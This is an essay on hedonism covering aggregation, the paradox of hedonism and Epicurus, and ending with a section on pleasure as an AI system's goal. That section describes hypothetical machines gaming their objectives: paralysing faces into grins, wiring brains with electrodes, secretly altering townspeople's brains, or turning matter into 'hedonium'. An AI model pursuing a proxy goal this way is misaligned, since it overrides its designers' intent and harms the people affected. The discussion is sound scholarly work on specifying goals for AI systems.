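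This method has trouble with rescues. Suppose a rescuer has time to reach only one of two sinking boats, one carrying a single person and the other carrying two. Each person's objection to being left behind is equally strong, so the method seems to allow saving the one. Scanlon replied that the second person in the fuller boat must make some difference, and so should break the tie. Others argue that the rescuer should toss a coin, which gives all three people an even chance. Suikkanen thinks the rescuer should obviously save the two, so he treats the coin toss as an absurd result, but he thinks a better version of Scanlon's theory can avoid it.

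A compromise is to add up harms only when they are close enough in size. This appeals because, as Kowalczyk notes in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, many people would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. On this view, the viewers' disappointments can never outweigh Jones's agony, while hundreds of deaths can outweigh one. The view faces several known puzzles, and Kowalczyk adds another. It also needs a cut-off somewhere between fingers and arms, which is as hard to place as the one between the pleasures of a Haydn quartet and warm water.

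Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that there is a real alternative to adding up gains and losses across people. She argues that many of the principles meant to replace this method turn out to rely on it, and that the rest work only for a few unusual cases at the margins of social life. Football broadcasting shows why this is a serious worry. Some of the engineers who climb masts so that other people can watch matches will eventually fall to their deaths. If no number of small pleasures could justify a death, it is hard to see how putting up a mast could be justified. Whoever decides how much to spend on safety harnesses has to compare lives with entertainment, even if a small risk that an engineer accepts for pay is different from a certain injury that somebody could stop now.

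The table shows that the replies deal with different cases. It is based on the assumptions that the theatregoers do not know the torture is real and that the monster gains slightly more than its victim loses.

| Case | Exclude malicious pleasure | Right not to be harmed | Compare people one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture before a sadistic crowd | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Torture before innocent theatregoers | No help | Forbids it | Forbids it |
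| The sheriff | No help | Forbids it | Leaves a tie |
| Jones and the broadcast | No help | No help | Requires the rescue |
| The utility monster | No help | Forbids it | Favours the monster |

Comparing people one at a time favours the monster because its gain is larger than any other person's loss. Someone who wants to use that method against the monster has to add that avoiding a loss matters more than receiving an equal gain.

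A hedonist can limit the adding of pleasures and pains across people either in her theory of right action or in her theory of value. On the first option, she says that the uninterrupted broadcast is the better outcome but that Jones's colleagues should free him anyway. On the second, she says that it is not the better outcome, because the value of an outcome is not simply the sum of everyone's pleasures and pains. She can take the second option and still hold that pleasure is the only good.

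### Accepting the verdict

Smart accepted that the sheriff should frame the man. When McCloskey wrote that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was "happy" to accept this, Smart protested that he was not happy about it and hoped such a case would never arise. He was also unhappy with the alternative, because an opponent of utilitarianism must sometimes choose much greater misery, "such as that of hundreds of people suffering painful deaths". He doubted that anyone could balance a serious injustice against hundreds of deaths, since one can feel pulled first one way and then the other. He thought there might be no ethical theory that fits all our attitudes.

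This defence is respectable in the sheriff's case. Anyone who tells the sheriff to refuse should be willing to imagine explaining this to the families of the people who died in the riots. The defence is much weaker in the other cases, where the utilitarian can point only to a very large number of small losses. If the organisers cancel the torture, 10,001 people enjoy their afternoon slightly less. If Jones's colleagues cut the wires, viewers miss part of a football match. Someone who accepts the utilitarian verdict in these cases has to believe that enough mild disappointments are worse than a man's agony.

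### Should a wrongdoer's gain count at all?

Law thinks the real complaint against utilitarians is that they count the criminal's pleasure at all, which he finds odious. This complaint does not depend on large crowds. Utilitarians will always condemn actual crimes, because the victim's suffering is so much greater than the criminal's pleasure. But in his example of a rape by several men, each man's pleasure moves the total slightly towards approval, although the crime seems worse the more men take part.

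The utilitarian can answer that each additional attacker makes the victim suffer more. If each gains 50 units of pleasure and adds 500 units to her suffering, each makes the total worse by 450. This answer does not cover a man who watches unseen through a window and adds nothing to her suffering. His pleasure improves the total, as the pleasure of Fletcher's torturer did.

Law also objects to the explanation that such acts are wrong because sadists later feel guilty. Playford points out that utilitarians don't need this explanation, because in their view the victim's pain is enough to make the act wrong. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection that utilitarians still count the pleasure of the man at the window in the crime's favour.

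A rule that a wrongdoer's gain never counts would go too far. A father who steals medicine for his dying daughter does something much less bad than a man who steals it to sell, if he does anything wrong at all, because of what each of them gains. We often have to weigh what someone stands to gain before we can tell whether he is a wrongdoer, so we cannot begin by excluding the gains of wrongdoers.

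A narrower rule would exclude only the enjoyment of the harm itself. Hedonists about value can accept this as a rule about what can justify an act. An arsonist who burns down an ugly house may give the neighbours a better view of the sea, but he cannot cite this benefit in his defence. Likewise, a hedonist can say that the pleasure of the man at the window makes the outcome slightly less bad but gives nobody any reason to commit or permit the crime. A critic who denies that the pleasure makes the outcome any less bad is rejecting the sufficiency claim, and needs Broad's argument about malicious pleasure to support that denial.

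Neither rule applies to the football fans, who have done nothing wrong and enjoy only the match. Their pleasure has to count for something. If Jones had only a cramped leg, his colleagues could reasonably ask him to wait until the match ended.

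## Seeking pleasure and living for pleasure

Most football fans want their team to win and don't watch a match as a way of getting pleasure. Many would sit through a miserable defeat rather than miss the match. A viewer who wanted only pleasure would change channels when his team went three goals down. All of these viewers would prefer to enjoy the evening, but only the one who changes channels treats enjoyment as his sole aim.

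Seeking pleasure means wanting it as one end among others, and those other ends limit how far a person pursues it. Living for pleasure means treating it as the one final end, to which everything else is a means. The difference is in what people want, which may not match what they believe is valuable. Someone can live for pleasure without having heard of hedonism, and a hedonist about value may want many things besides pleasure.

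### Three tests and a pill

We can ask three questions about a person:

1. Is pleasure the only thing she wants for its own sake?
2. Can her other ends limit how much pleasure she pursues?
3. Does she value friends, art and work only as means to pleasure?

Someone who lives for pleasure answers yes, no and yes.

Suppose Clara loves music, while Max listens to it only for pleasure. Every Friday, both go to a three-hour concert and enjoy it at an average intensity of 4, for a total of 12 units of pleasure. One Friday, a chemist offers them a safe pill that gives 12 units over three hours without any music, at a tenth of the price of a ticket. Max takes the pill, because he can spend what he saves on more pleasure. Clara goes to the concert. She likes pleasure too, so she might take the pill on a night when nobody is playing. After a wretched week, she might even skip the concert for a pill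 that gave 40 units, but she would still love music.

Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the pill does not produce the experience of hearing music, so Clara is not choosing between real and simulated music. On an attitudinal account, the pill cannot give her the pleasure she takes in the music, because that pleasure is about the music. It can only give her an equal amount of pleasure in something else, such as a warm feeling in her limbs.

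We cannot tell what someone wants from the choice alone. Max might go to the concert because he distrusts pills, and Clara might take the pill because she has flu. We learn more by asking what each would lose if the orchestra cancelled and the chemist handed out free pills. Max would lose nothing, but Clara would miss something she wanted, even if her pill were strong enough to make up for the disappointment.

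The three tests usually agree, but not always. A man might want both pleasure and beauty for their own sakes, but use beauty only to choose between equal pleasures. Although he does not treat beauty merely as a means, it never limits his pursuit of pleasure, so he comes close to living for pleasure. Restraint alone does not show that someone has other ends. If Max refuses a fourth drink because of tomorrow's headache, he is limiting one pleasure for the sake of his total pleasure. Living for pleasure is not always selfish, either. A utilitarian might give up most of her own pleasure to increase other people's, and still value music only for the pleasure it gives.

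If psychological hedonism is true, everyone is like Max, and Clara is wrong about her own motives. The pill is a good test of this view. If Clara wants music only for the pleasure she expects, she should lose interest in the concert once she believes the pill is just as pleasant and much cheaper.

Sidgwick gave a more realistic test in *Pleasure and Desire* (1872). A man devoted to truth, beauty or a cause may not know for years whether he serves it for its own sake or for the pleasure he finds in it. When serving it requires a sacrifice, he can ask whether the sacrifice is worth making and whether it will bring him enough pleasure to make up for it, and he may answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Sidgwick found an example in Mill, who had claimed that we desire things in proportion to how pleasant we find the idea of them, but who also wrote that he would rather go to hell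 than call God good if God was not good in any sense he could understand. Hell is by definition the most painful place to be, so Mill could hardly have found the idea of it the most pleasant.

### Food and stones

Joseph Butler thought that living only for one's own happiness would make happiness impossible. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things such as food, honour or another person's good. He pointed out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and explained this by our having an appetite for food and none for stones. His argument runs:

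1. Happiness consists in getting particular things that we want.
2. We can get it only if we want those things, and not just happiness.
3. Someone wholly taken up with self-love would not want anything except happiness.
4. So he could not be happy.

Butler thought self-love had some use, since it can lead a person to pursue what he already wants, as when a hungry man looks for a restaurant. But it cannot take the place of his hunger. Butler also thought a person can watch his own interest so closely that he misses pleasures within his reach, which other people are free to notice.

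People tend to assume that caring about others competes with caring about oneself, but they don't assume this about ambition. Butler replied that an ambitious man and a benevolent man both want something other than their own pleasure, and both enjoy getting it. If both fail, he argued, the benevolent man is better off because he can still be glad that he tried to do good. This comparison leaves out some of the burdens of benevolence, such as having more people to worry about. That worry can last as long as one loves them, whereas a man who wants only a title can stop worrying once he has it.

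Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case, since many pleasures come without any earlier desire. A man walking home may enjoy the smell of lilac without having wanted to smell anything. Sidgwick thought a creature could conceivably desire only pleasures of this kind. The example of the stone does not rule this out. A baby enjoys her first taste of honey without having wanted honey, so perhaps the only reason a stone gives no pleasure is that it tastes of nothing and hurts the throat.

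A defender of Butler can say that the walker wants the smell of lilac once he notices it, and that this desire makes the smell pleasant. This keeps the connection between pleasure and desire, but the desire no longer has to come before the experience. Someone who set out wanting only pleasure could then acquire other desires. He would get his pleasure, but he would also begin to want the smell of lilac for its own sake, and to that extent would no longer be living for pleasure.

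### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick still believed Butler was right about much, and probably most, of human life. In his example of fox-hunting, nobody looks forward to a dead fox before the hunt, but during it the rider desperately wants to catch the fox, and his enjoyment depends on this desire. If he thinks too much about enjoying himself, he never becomes eager enough to enjoy himself fully. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism: "the self-regarding impulse, if too predominant, defeats its own end." He thought the same was true of scholars, who need to be curious about their subject, of artists, who need to be absorbed in their work, and of people who enjoy helping others.

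Sidgwick noticed hardly any such effect with bodily pleasures. A glutton who walks to work up an appetite is aiming at the pleasure of eating, and this does not make him less hungry or spoil his dinner. Sidgwick used this to explain why ordinary people who make pleasure their goal tend to end up pursuing bodily pleasures, which suffer least from direct pursuit. He thought philosophers who make pleasure their goal often avoid this, because their curiosity is strong enough to survive the pursuit of pleasure.

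Goldman (2016), in *Pleasure (and Happiness and Good Lives)*, makes a similar distinction. We sometimes aim directly at sensory pleasures, such as that of a massage. But a golfer who enjoys a round was aiming to play golf, and the pleasure is a by-product. Goldman adds that when we are most absorbed in an activity, we notice how much we enjoy it only when we look back or look ahead. So pursuing pleasure does not always reduce it. Max can book a massage and enjoy it as much as anyone, but he will have more trouble enjoying golf if he does not care about the game.

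Mill thought he had experienced the paradox himself. In his *Autobiography*, he describes coming out of a period of depression believing that people are happy only if their minds are fixed on something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the happiness of others. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, quotes his best-known remark: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Mill's experience is weak evidence that pursuing happiness makes people unhappy. Depression can take the enjoyment out of life whatever a person is aiming at, and it gives people a reason to ask whether they are happy. Mill's remark is also about checking whether one is happy, which is different from aiming to be happy. A violinist may play purely for pleasure without ever thinking about how she feels, and someone who cares only about duty could check his mood every hour.

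An experiment on the paradox of hedonism has to separate the effect of aiming at pleasure from the effect of checking whether one feels it. Researchers could play the same piece of music to three groups, asking one simply to listen, another to try to feel as happy as possible, and the third to rate their happiness every few seconds. If the group giving ratings was the only one to enjoy the music less, this would suggest that checking reduces enjoyment. If the group trying to feel happy also enjoyed it less, this would suggest that the aim itself reduces enjoyment too. If checking does reduce enjoyment, that would also be a problem for studies like the one by Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, whose participants continuously rated their pleasure while looking at an image.

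A survey would have to measure hoping to be happy separately from worrying about not being happy enough. A woman who would like to enjoy life more, and does something about it when she can, is only seeking pleasure. If only the people who worried had worse lives, that would be a reason to worry less, not to stop seeking pleasure. It would also be hard to tell whether worrying had made their lives worse, because unhappy people have more to worry about. We would learn little about living for pleasure from either the survey or the experiment, because someone can call happiness extremely important, or try to feel happy for ten minutes in a laboratory, and still want many other things for their own sakes.

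### Bradley's attack

In *Pleasure for Pleasure's Sake*, an essay in *Ethical Studies* (1876), Bradley argued that living for pleasure fails because a person wants to be satisfied with his life as a whole, but pleasures are a "perishing series", each of which is gone as soon as he has felt it. Adding them up does not help. A boy told to fetch all the apples he can carry ends up with a definite number of apples, but nobody ever has all his pleasures, because there are more to come while he is alive and he has none once he is dead.

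Bradley thought the hedonist faced a dilemma. If happiness is the greatest possible sum of pleasures, nobody reaches it, because one more pleasure is always conceivable. If it is as much pleasure as a person can get, and people always do whatever seems most pleasant to them, everyone is already as happy as they can be.

These arguments seem weak to me. Someone can try to walk as many miles as possible this year, and can tell a good year from a bad one, even though she will never have all the miles at once and could always have walked another. Similarly, a hedonist can prefer a life with more pleasure to one with less without expecting to possess the total at any moment. The dilemma also depends on psychological hedonism, which Sidgwick had rejected. Bradley himself withdrew part of the argument in later notes, conceding that a hedonist can aim at whatever will produce the greatest surplus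 of pleasure over the period we can foresee. He still objected that we want something like a whole life, and that the bare idea of pleasure lacks most of what we want from it.

Bradley's best argument is about a sensible man who has learned from the paradox. This man settles for a fair amount of pleasure and follows some ordinary way of living without thinking much about how pleasant it is. He enjoys what comes his way but does not go to great lengths for it. Bradley imagined the man's puzzlement at being advised to live like this: "It seems strange to have a mark one must not look at." The man still says that pleasure is his end. Bradley replied that it no longer is, because the man now has interests that he does not think of as means to pleasure.

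If such a man refuses Max's pill because he would rather play in his amateur orchestra, Bradley is right about him. He seeks pleasure but no longer lives for it. This is a good objection to living for pleasure as a way to get the most pleasure, at least for people who want the pleasures of work, art and friendship. But the man may still believe that his orchestra is good only because of the pleasure it gives, so the objection does not refute hedonism about value.

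### Epicurus

The Greek philosopher Epicurus is the best example of someone who made pleasure the goal of life without becoming like the exhausted pleasure-hunter Bradley described. Heathwood quotes him as saying that "from pleasure we begin every act of choice and avoidance". Yet Epicurus recommended few desires, restraint and the company of friends. He rated mental pleasures above bodily ones, partly because the mind can also enjoy the past and the future, and he greatly valued freedom from pain.

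Someone who lives for pleasure has reason to show restraint once we count the after-effects. Suppose a feast gives two hours of pleasure at intensity 8, followed by six hours of indigestion at intensity 3. Its total is (2 × 8) − (6 × 3) = −2. A two-hour supper of bread, cheese and conversation, with pleasure at intensity 4, totals 2 × 4 = 8, so he will choose the supper if he compares the totals.

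Epicurus's emphasis on freedom from pain also changes the goal. On Bentham's measure, an hour without pleasure or pain adds nothing to the total, so a calm life has a high total only if the calm is itself pleasant. Bradley thought that people who fail to find happiness in pleasure end up merely trying to avoid pain. Epicurus made avoiding pain part of his plan from the start, and it is easier than seeking ever more pleasure. His plan also fits what is true in Butler's argument, because he told people to want things they could easily get, not to want only pleasure.

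By the three tests, Epicurus still lived for pleasure. Pleasure was his end, and he limited a particular pleasure only for the sake of more pleasure or less pain later. His advice about friendship is the hardest to reconcile with this. If a person wants friends only for the pleasure and security they bring, he has no reason to refuse a pill that would give him the same calm without them. A follower of Epicurus could answer that nobody gets the full pleasure of friendship while thinking of his friends in this way. That is probably true, but then he should learn to care about his friends for their own sakes, and he will no longer be living only for pleasure.

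### Can a hedonist love a friend?

Hedonists about value can accept most of this, because they need not say that anyone should always aim at pleasure. A doctor who thinks sleep is good for an insomniac will not tell him to lie in bed trying hard to fall asleep. Sidgwick thought that in ordinary life the desire for pleasure can alternate with the desire for other things. An enthusiast loses himself in his work, notices from time to time how much he enjoys it, and goes back to it encouraged.

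The American philosopher Peter Railton described a more stable arrangement, which Dietz discusses. A sophisticated hedonist wants friends, music and work for their own sakes, but would give them up if she came to believe that they no longer had the right connection with pleasure. Railton called this a "counterfactual condition". The hedonist does not have to think about it while listening to music or talking to a friend.

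Suppose Ruth is a hedonist about value and her friend Tom is in hospital and poor company. Each visit lowers her pleasure by 3 units and raises his by 5. An egoist who counted only her own pleasure would stay at home. Ruth counts Tom's pleasure as well, so she has a reason to go, and she can want him to be happy for his own sake. But a stranger in the next ward would gain 6 units from the same visit. If Ruth wants only the greatest total of pleasure, she should visit the stranger instead.

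The sophisticated hedonist can reply that people who are loyal to friends probably produce more pleasure over a lifetime than people who recalculate before each visit. Ruth therefore has a hedonist reason to be loyal, and a loyal person visits Tom because he is Tom. How real this loyalty is depends on how often she applies Railton's condition. If she reviews the friendship every week, she is back to calculating, and if she never reviews it, her hedonism has no effect on how she treats him. She might review it only when something has gone badly wrong, such as when the friendship is ruining several people's lives. Most people's friendships have such limits, and the fact that a woman would have left her friend if he had become violent does not usually lead us to say she never loved him.

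I think Ruth can love Tom for his own sake, then, but her view of that love is uncomfortable. Suppose someone could replace Tom with a slightly more delightful friend, Tom would be just as happy elsewhere, and neither he nor Ruth would remember the other. Ruth may refuse, as the father in Nebel's example refuses to exchange his daughter. But as a hedonist about value, she doesn't believe Tom is valuable apart from pleasure, so she has to think that the exchange would be an improvement and that her refusal, however natural, is a mistake.

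### Turning the paradox against hedonism

Dietz argues that this combination is irrational, and uses it to build an objection to hedonism itself. His target is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone, and therefore the only thing desirable for its own sake. The argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. A rational person who believes that something is not desirable for its own sake will not want it for its own sake.
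2. Someone who accepts hedonism believes that nothing except pleasure is desirable for its own sake.
3. So a rational hedonist wants nothing except pleasure for its own sake.
4. Rational people who want nothing except pleasure for its own sake will have great difficulty getting it.
5. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who accepted it would have great difficulty getting what it calls good.
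6. So, other things equal, we should reject hedonism.

Dietz supports the link between belief and desire with examples. If someone obsessed with beating a video game suddenly saw that winning was pointless, it would be odd for him to want to win as much as before. It would be just as odd for a medical student to say that surgery is the only desirable speciality but strongly want to go into dermatology. Dietz claims only that a rational person stops wanting a thing once she believes there is nothing desirable about it. He does not claim that we must want everything we think desirable, or that a baby needs a belief about milk before she can want it.

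Sidgwick's fox-hunter is a problem for this claim. The hunter knows that the dead fox is worthless to him, but he wants to catch it anyway, and he would not enjoy the hunt without that desire. Chess players similarly try hard to win games that they know do not matter. Sidgwick called the hunter's desire irrational, so Dietz could agree about the case and say that it supports his view. The hedonist would then have to recommend being irrational for a few hours at a time. This is not obviously absurd for hunting or chess, but it is harder to accept as a description of how Ruth should feel about Tom for the rest of her life.

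The claim that wanting only pleasure prevents people from getting it depends on Butler's account of pleasure. If pleasure comes from satisfying desires, a person needs to want something besides pleasure to get any. Dietz argues that on this account the difficulty would affect all rational people, including unselfish ones. Someone whose only desire was for everyone to have pleasure could enjoy seeing others happy, but could not enjoy pizza, films or hiking, because she would have no interest in them. If everybody were like her, nobody would enjoy anything, since there would be no happiness for anyone to be pleased about.

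Hedonists who think pleasure is a felt quality can reject this step. On their account, the smell of lilac can be pleasant whether or not anyone wants it, and the paradox is just a common fact about human psychology. That would not be enough for Dietz's argument, which concerns all rational people. His objection is therefore strongest against attitudinal hedonists, who had the better explanation of why a benefit must engage its recipient.

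It is also open to doubt whether a true theory of value should be useful to those who believe it. A patient may get worse when she learns that she is ill, but she is still ill. Dietz accepts that the truth could be bad for us, so he qualifies the requirement with "other things equal". He also sets aside misfortunes such as a demon that punishes people for holding a belief. He thinks that we look for a theory of value partly to learn what to care about, so it counts against a theory if caring about what is good according to that theory stops rational people from getting it. This gives some reason to prefer a rival to hedonism when the other arguments are evenly balanced, but I doubt that it gives more.

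Some rivals to hedonism face the same argument. Dietz shows that it applies to the theory that only the satisfaction of desires is good for us, because a person who wanted only to have her desires satisfied would have no other desire to satisfy. It also applies to the theory that the good is having friends or knowledge while wanting them for their own sakes. Someone who believed this would want the combination of having friends and wanting them, rather than wanting friends for their own sakes, so she would lack the second half of the combination.

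Dietz offers the same solution for all three theories. A hedonist can say that a thing is good for a person just when, and because, she takes pleasure in it, instead of saying that the pleasure is what is good for her. On this version, the concert itself is good for Clara, and her pleasure explains why. She can accept the theory and still rationally want to hear the music for its own sake.

This answers the paradox but gives up the necessity claim, since music is now intrinsically good and is not a pleasure. A hedonist might not mind, because the new version can still tie the amount of value to the amount of pleasure. It also keeps something like Railton's condition. If Clara stopped enjoying music, concerts would stop being good for her, and if she believed the theory, she could not rationally keep wanting to hear them for their own sake.

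## Pleasure as the goal given to an AI system

Habits and feelings, such as shame at hurting people, may still restrain someone who lives for pleasure, but a machine whose designers gave it pleasure as its only goal might have no such restraints. Since the early 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what such a machine would do. Most of them consider a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, because a weak machine with a bad goal could do only limited harm.

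### Machines that learn from happy faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) made one of the early proposals to give AI systems values based on human happiness. He preferred values to laws like Isaac Asimov's "A robot may not injure a human being", which he argued are too ambiguous to control a machine that could search them for loopholes. Designers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard developed the proposal in a book and a conference paper in 2002.

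Hibbard did not want the machine to maximise a single number. He warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 8, 7 and −3. Their average is 4, but if the third person dies it rises to 7.5. Rewarding total happiness has the same problem, since the total rises from 12 to 15. Hibbard's model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. In the 2002 paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he added that the machine should balance immediate gratification against people's long-term happiness.

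Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's goal. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Yudkowsky later asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture would not fool it.

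The smiling faces show only that a machine may measure happiness badly, which a better detector would fix. They are no objection to hedonism, because a picture feels nothing and a hedonist would see no value in it. But people on the drug really are happy, so better detection would not help. Hibbard's reply about family and freedom describes what makes people happy now. A machine that learned all this would have reason to provide families and freedom only until it found something that made people happier. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the happiness in her voice, but his machine might pursue only the happiness.

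Hibbard eventually accepted much of this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and that the argument about smiling faces was now moot. By then he had described the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", so replacing happiness with satisfaction had not removed the problem.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

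Yudkowsky made a more philosophical case in a 2007 essay, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

He thought that some things he valued could not exist without people. He said he would not value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures in a room where nobody ever saw them. He thought that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it, which is close to Moore's idea of an organic whole. He also cared how people became happy. If a hidden manipulator had arranged everything, he would think less of the result even if nobody ever found out.

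Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill shows what he wants, but a hedonist can reply that he wants the wrong thing, as she can about people who refuse Nozick's experience machine. That reply is less helpful to someone designing an AI system, because the people who would live with the system's choices have a strong interest in what it pursues, whether or not their values are correct. The essay is therefore better evidence about what goal people would accept than about whether hedonism is true.

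### A universe of hedonium

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these problems to a wider audience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he pointed out that programming languages contain no term for "happiness", so a programmer would have to define it. The definition would ultimately have to be in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of a computer's memory, because explaining one vague human idea by another would not be enough.

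A powerful machine might then find an unexpected way to satisfy the definition. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' summary of the book gives the example of a machine told to make people smile, which paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine might well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal would give it no reason to do what they meant.

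Bostrom's most extreme case is a machine with hedonism as its final goal. It converts all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, Carl Shulman introduced the word in 2012. Bostrom supposes that the machine would run digital minds in a state of euphoria and save resources by leaving out whatever pleasure did not require, which might include memory, perception and language. Many minds might also share most of their computing machinery.

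In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate how the world built by a pleasure-maximizing machine would depend on its designers' definition of pleasure. Some neuroscientists think that certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. A machine using this definition could add the gloss to every human sensation, which Muehlhauser and Helm compare to Nozick's experience machine, or rewire people to feel it while lying motionless on the ground. If the designers counted any reward signal as pleasure, the machine could instead build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number. Muehlhauser and Helm think our dislike of such worlds suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

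A hedonist can object that some of these minds would feel no pleasure. A number in a computer's memory may not feel like anything, and if pleasure is an attitude, a mind without perception or memory may have nothing to be pleased about. But this is an objection to the machine's definition of pleasure. If the definition were right and the minds really were in bliss, a hedonist about value would have to say that a universe full of them was the best possible.

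Bostrom considered what we should do if hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be the true morality. He was inclined to prefer giving an AI system almost everything but keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and other animals could flourish. The system would still have a hundred billion galaxies. He thought this arrangement was consistent with giving morality great weight.

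The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he argues that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the decision because they become hedonium whether or not we keep the Milky Way. He supposes that the preserve would hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium in the same space would hold 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Keeping the preserve would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the universe, but 10²¹ happier beings for each one in the preserve. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but denies that someone who chose it would be giving morality great weight.

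I think Häggström is right if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Someone who is confident that we may keep the Milky Way should therefore doubt that theory. But the theory's mistake could be its rule of maximising rather than its view of what is good. A hedonist who rejects the rule can say that hedonium would be a better use of the galaxy, but that nobody may kill its inhabitants to make room for it.

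Designers could avoid the question by letting a superintelligence discover moral truth for itself, but only if moral truths exist, the machine could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) doubts that all these conditions hold. If they do hold and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, he says, building the machine would doom us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but the machine would not adopt it unprompted, its designers have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

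### What one missing good costs

Few people would make pleasure a machine's only goal, but designers could easily leave out one of several goods. How much value is lost depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a machine has 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure, *p*, and some other good, *a*. If its designers told it to value only pleasure, it will put all 10 units into pleasure. The table compares this with two other divisions.

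| Units for pleasure | Units for the other good | Value if it is √*p* + √*a* | Value if it is *p* × *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

With the square roots, each good has value by itself, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Leaving out the second good then loses 29% of the value that an equal division would produce. With the product, neither good has any value without the other, as in an extreme kind of organic whole, so leaving one out loses all of the value.

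The same difference matters for Yudkowsky's well-known claim, quoted by IEET, that getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Suppose there are ten goods and 10 units to divide among them. Under the square-root rule, giving each good one unit produces a value of 10. A machine whose goal includes only nine of the goods gives each of them 10 ÷ 9 units, for a value of 9 × √(10 ÷ 9) = 9.49. That is nearly 95% of the best result, so the claim is false for goods that combine in this way. Under the product rule, the same machine produces a value of zero, because the tenth good gets no units.

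Yudkowsky uses novelty as his example. Beings who shared nearly all our values, but were much less easily bored, might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience with tiny variations. If he is right that this would be almost worthless, then a lack of novelty removes most of the value of the other goods, as well as the value novelty itself would add. His view that the replays would be almost worthless is a value judgment, and someone who thinks a repeated pleasure is still worth having will disagree.

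Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They modelled a world with limited resources, a person who values several features of it, and a machine whose reward depends on only some of those features. They found conditions under which a machine that keeps pursuing its reward makes the world arbitrarily bad for the person. Letting the person revise the reward along the way could give better results.

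Including every good in the goal may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its designers trained it to pursue both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. If its goal trades one off against the other in the wrong way, the agent can still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

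Fixed weights can make a machine ignore one of the two goods in the table. Suppose the designers tell it to maximise 0.51*p* + 0.49*a*. An equal division scores 2.55 + 2.45 = 5, while pleasure alone scores 5.1, so the machine ignores the other good, as it would if the goal had left that good out. Using square roots in the goal would prevent this. Even with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a machine that maximised 0.75√*p* + 0.25√*a* would divide the resources 9 to 1. That is only about 11% worse than an equal division if the true value is √*p* + √*a*, but 64% worse if it is the product *pa*.

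### False goods and missing limits

A goal can be wrong because it rewards something bad, even if it leaves out nothing good. A machine that is rewarded for smiles will count the grin on a paralysed face, although the person may be terrified. Adding a reward for friendship would not help much, because the machine would still score higher by paralysing people, so its designers need to stop rewarding smiles.

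Even a small reward for the wrong thing can keep an AI system from doing what its designers wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal and an intermediate state that is useful for reaching it. The designers mistakenly give the agent a little reward for being in the intermediate state. Suppose the final goal earns 100 but can be reached only once every 100 steps, with nothing earned in between, while each step in the intermediate state earns 5, a twentieth as much. Pursuing the final goal then earns an average of only 1 per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

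Another mistake is to place no limits on how the machine achieves its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. Suppose a machine can improve life in a town either by offering people help they are free to refuse, which produces 100 units of pleasure, or by secretly altering their brains, which produces 110. If its only goal is pleasure, it alters their brains. Adding friendship to the goal may not change this. If the open method produces 100 units of friendship and the secret one 105, the totals are 200 and 215, so the machine still alters their brains, now for the sake of friendship as well as pleasure.

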